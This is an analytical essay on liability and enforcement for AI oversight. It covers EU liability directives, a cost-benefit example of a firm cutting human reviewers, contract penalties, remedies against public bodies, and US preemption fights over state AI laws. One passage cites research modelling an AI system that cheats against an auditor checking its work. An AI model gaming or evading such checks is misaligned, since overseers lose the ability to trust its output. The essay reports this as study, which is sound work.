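Personal liability is rare. After fining the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, the Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally responsible, because the company had not changed its conduct after earlier fines. The threat could be useful against a foreign company with no European assets to seize. But in a large organisation, managers might respond by making a junior reviewer formally responsible for every decision.

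### Who has to prove what

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, but in an ordinary negligence claim the injured person must prove carelessness, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose a recruiter rejects a woman after software ranks her low. To win damages, she might have to prove that the recruiter supervised the software carelessly and that a careful recruiter would have given her the job. Proving the first depends on the employer's records, and proving the second may be impossible.

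In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the software's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer notes that no replacement is planned. Claimants therefore depend on national rules of evidence, which differ by country.

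Logs matter more as a result, and the AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for many claims. A legislature could require organisations to keep logs until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed. Storing logs for longer creates privacy risks, so the legislature should also limit who can read them.

Member states must apply the EU's revised Product Liability Directive to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

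These rules would help a patient injured because the stop function on a hospital's dosing software failed. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a breach of the oversight requirement could itself support a presumption that the software was defective. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, not purely financial loss or discrimination. A woman who wrongly loses her rent assistance could therefore claim only if the episode caused a medically recognised illness. Even then, her claim would be against the software's manufacturer, not the benefits office that overloaded its reviewers.

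### When it pays to break the rule

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion uses a high-risk AI system to screen job applicants. It can save €20 million a year by cutting most of the reviewers who check the results. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If each year of the breach carries a 5% chance of that fine, the expected fine is €15 million a year. A company that cares only about money will therefore cut the reviewers and expect to gain €5 million a year.

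Each row below makes one change to that example.

| Change | Expected cost per year | Gain or loss from cutting reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | €15 million | Gains €5 million |
| Regulator fines at 46% of the maximum, as with Uber | €6.9 million | Gains €13.1 million |
| Maximum fine rises to 4% of turnover | €20 million | Breaks even |
| Chance of a fine rises to 7% | €21 million | Loses €1 million |
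| An order to stop, costing €150 million in lost business, accompanies the fine | €22.5 million | Loses €2.5 million |
| Applicants also have a 60% chance of winning €10 million in damages | €21 million | Loses €1 million |

If the regulator imposes the maximum fine, a small rise in the chance of being fined is enough to change the company's choice. If the fine is 46% of the maximum, as Uber's was, the chance would have to be about 14.5%. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the company pays the €300 million six years later and could earn 5% a year in the meantime, the fine costs it only about €224 million in today's terms. The €20 million the company saves each year is roughly the EHRC's whole annual budget.

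Companies also worry about their reputation and their staff, and few managers know the chance of a fine. The calculation still shows why a high maximum fine can have little effect when regulators rarely investigate.

Raising the maximum fine can also reduce how often regulators inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model where an auditor checks an AI system's work, and the same reasoning applies to companies. With a €300 million fine, the company does equally well on average by complying or cheating when the chance of a fine is 6.7%. If the fine doubles, a 3.3% chance has the same effect, so a regulator with other priorities can inspect half as often.

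In this kind of model, the rate of cheating depends on the regulator's costs and rewards. If an inspection costs €100,000 and catching a breach is worth €1 million to the regulator, inspecting is worthwhile only when more than 10% of companies cheat. Cheating therefore settles at about 10%, whatever the fine. Laboratory experiments only partly support this, because higher penalties did reduce inspections but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. A legislature that raises fines should also fund a minimum number of inspections, so that the regulator can't respond by doing fewer.

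### Can a contract penalty prove that oversight is real?

A customer usually can't see whether capable people oversee a supplier's AI. Bauer (2026) models whether the supplier can prove that they do by promising a large payment if the work fails. The model covers contracts between businesses and does not apply to public fines.

Suppose the work is worth €100,000, and the customer can prove a failure in court 85% of the time. If the reviewer uses the same AI model as the person who produced the work, both may miss the same errors. If this lowers the chance of proof by 40%, to 51%, the supplier must promise to pay at least €196,000 (€100,000 divided by 0.51) to compensate the customer on average. The supplier must also have that much money or insurance, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of almost twice the loss.

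American courts generally limit agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss, so in the model this promise fails there. Since a 2015 ruling, English courts have enforced larger payments that protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that an English court would recognise human capability as such an interest only in cases where the promise could work at the level businesses expect courts to enforce. The law then depends partly on what businesses expect it to be:

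next enforceable multiple = 1 + 3 × F(m)

Here *m* is the multiple of the loss that businesses expect courts to enforce, and F(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work. With Bauer's figures, if businesses expect a multiple of 1.5, promises work in about 1% of cases, so the average enforceable multiple is only 1.03 and expectations fall. If they expect 2.5, promises work in 77% of cases, so the average is 3.3 and expectations rise. The tipping point is 1.77, below which the multiple falls to 1, where no promise can prove anything, and above which it rises to 4.

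Insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026. In the model, if suppliers can't afford to pay 1.77 times the value of the work for long enough, expectations collapse and stay low even after insurance returns.

The theory about courts is speculative. Bauer acknowledges that no court has recognised human capability as a protected interest, and the figure of 4 comes from one line of English litigation about default interest on a loan. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that can't show whether judges behave as the model assumes. Businesses can also avoid the rule on penalties by making the price depend on performance. For example, a public buyer could pay the full price only if an independent test shows that reviewers catch enough errors.

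Calculating the necessary payment is more useful because it doesn't depend on how courts form their views. Better logs raise the chance of proof. Using a different AI model for the review could also help. If that cuts the loss from shared errors from 40% to 20%, the necessary payment falls from €196,000 to €147,000.

### Enforcing duties against the state

Fines work less well against public bodies. The GDPR and the AI Act let each EU country decide whether regulators may fine them. Germany generally forbids data protection fines against public authorities, and France exempts the state itself. The Netherlands allows such fines, and in 2021 its regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal. But that fine only moved money from one part of the state to another, and it was far smaller than the compensation the government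 later paid.

In the United States, states are usually immune from claims for damages in federal court. People can sue individual officials, but those officials generally don't have to pay unless they violated clearly established law. An official who uses a new kind of software can argue that no earlier case made its use clearly illegal. State law sometimes allows damages when federal law doesn't, as it did for people Michigan falsely accused of fraud. Federal judges can also order state officials to stop a continuing violation, which helps future claimants but doesn't repay past losses.

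Against a benefits agency, a rule that makes unlawful decisions void is often more effective than a fine. The agency must then restore the payments to the people it harmed. A power to suspend the system would also protect future claimants.

### Federal attempts to override US state laws

Many of the American duties described so far come from states, and the federal government is trying to override some of them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

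Congress can override state law by statute, and federal agencies can do so only within powers Congress has given them. An executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Its proposal would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

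In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflict. The FTC (2026) objects that Colorado's act appears to force companies to change their models' outputs. The privacy group EPIC replies that the agency has no authority to override state law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that such a statement creates no new legal obligations by itself, though a company could cite it when challenging a state law.

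By then Colorado had replaced its act. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and in May, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based mainly on notices. According to EPIC, the new law drops many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced the legislature, but it was already planning to revise the act.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. A draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The later bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate organisations that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. California's rule on dismissals would probably survive because it binds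 employers.

The bill would also create federal penalties. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, describes fines of up to $10 million per violation per day under the power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wilful violations would be crimes. If the developer challenged an order, the government would have to justify it.

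Supporters of a national standard can fairly argue that 50 sets of rules for the same model would be expensive and might conflict. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that federal law would set only a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and courts would have to decide which laws count as more protective if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits. Congress has not passed any version, so state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them. Democrats take control of the House in January.
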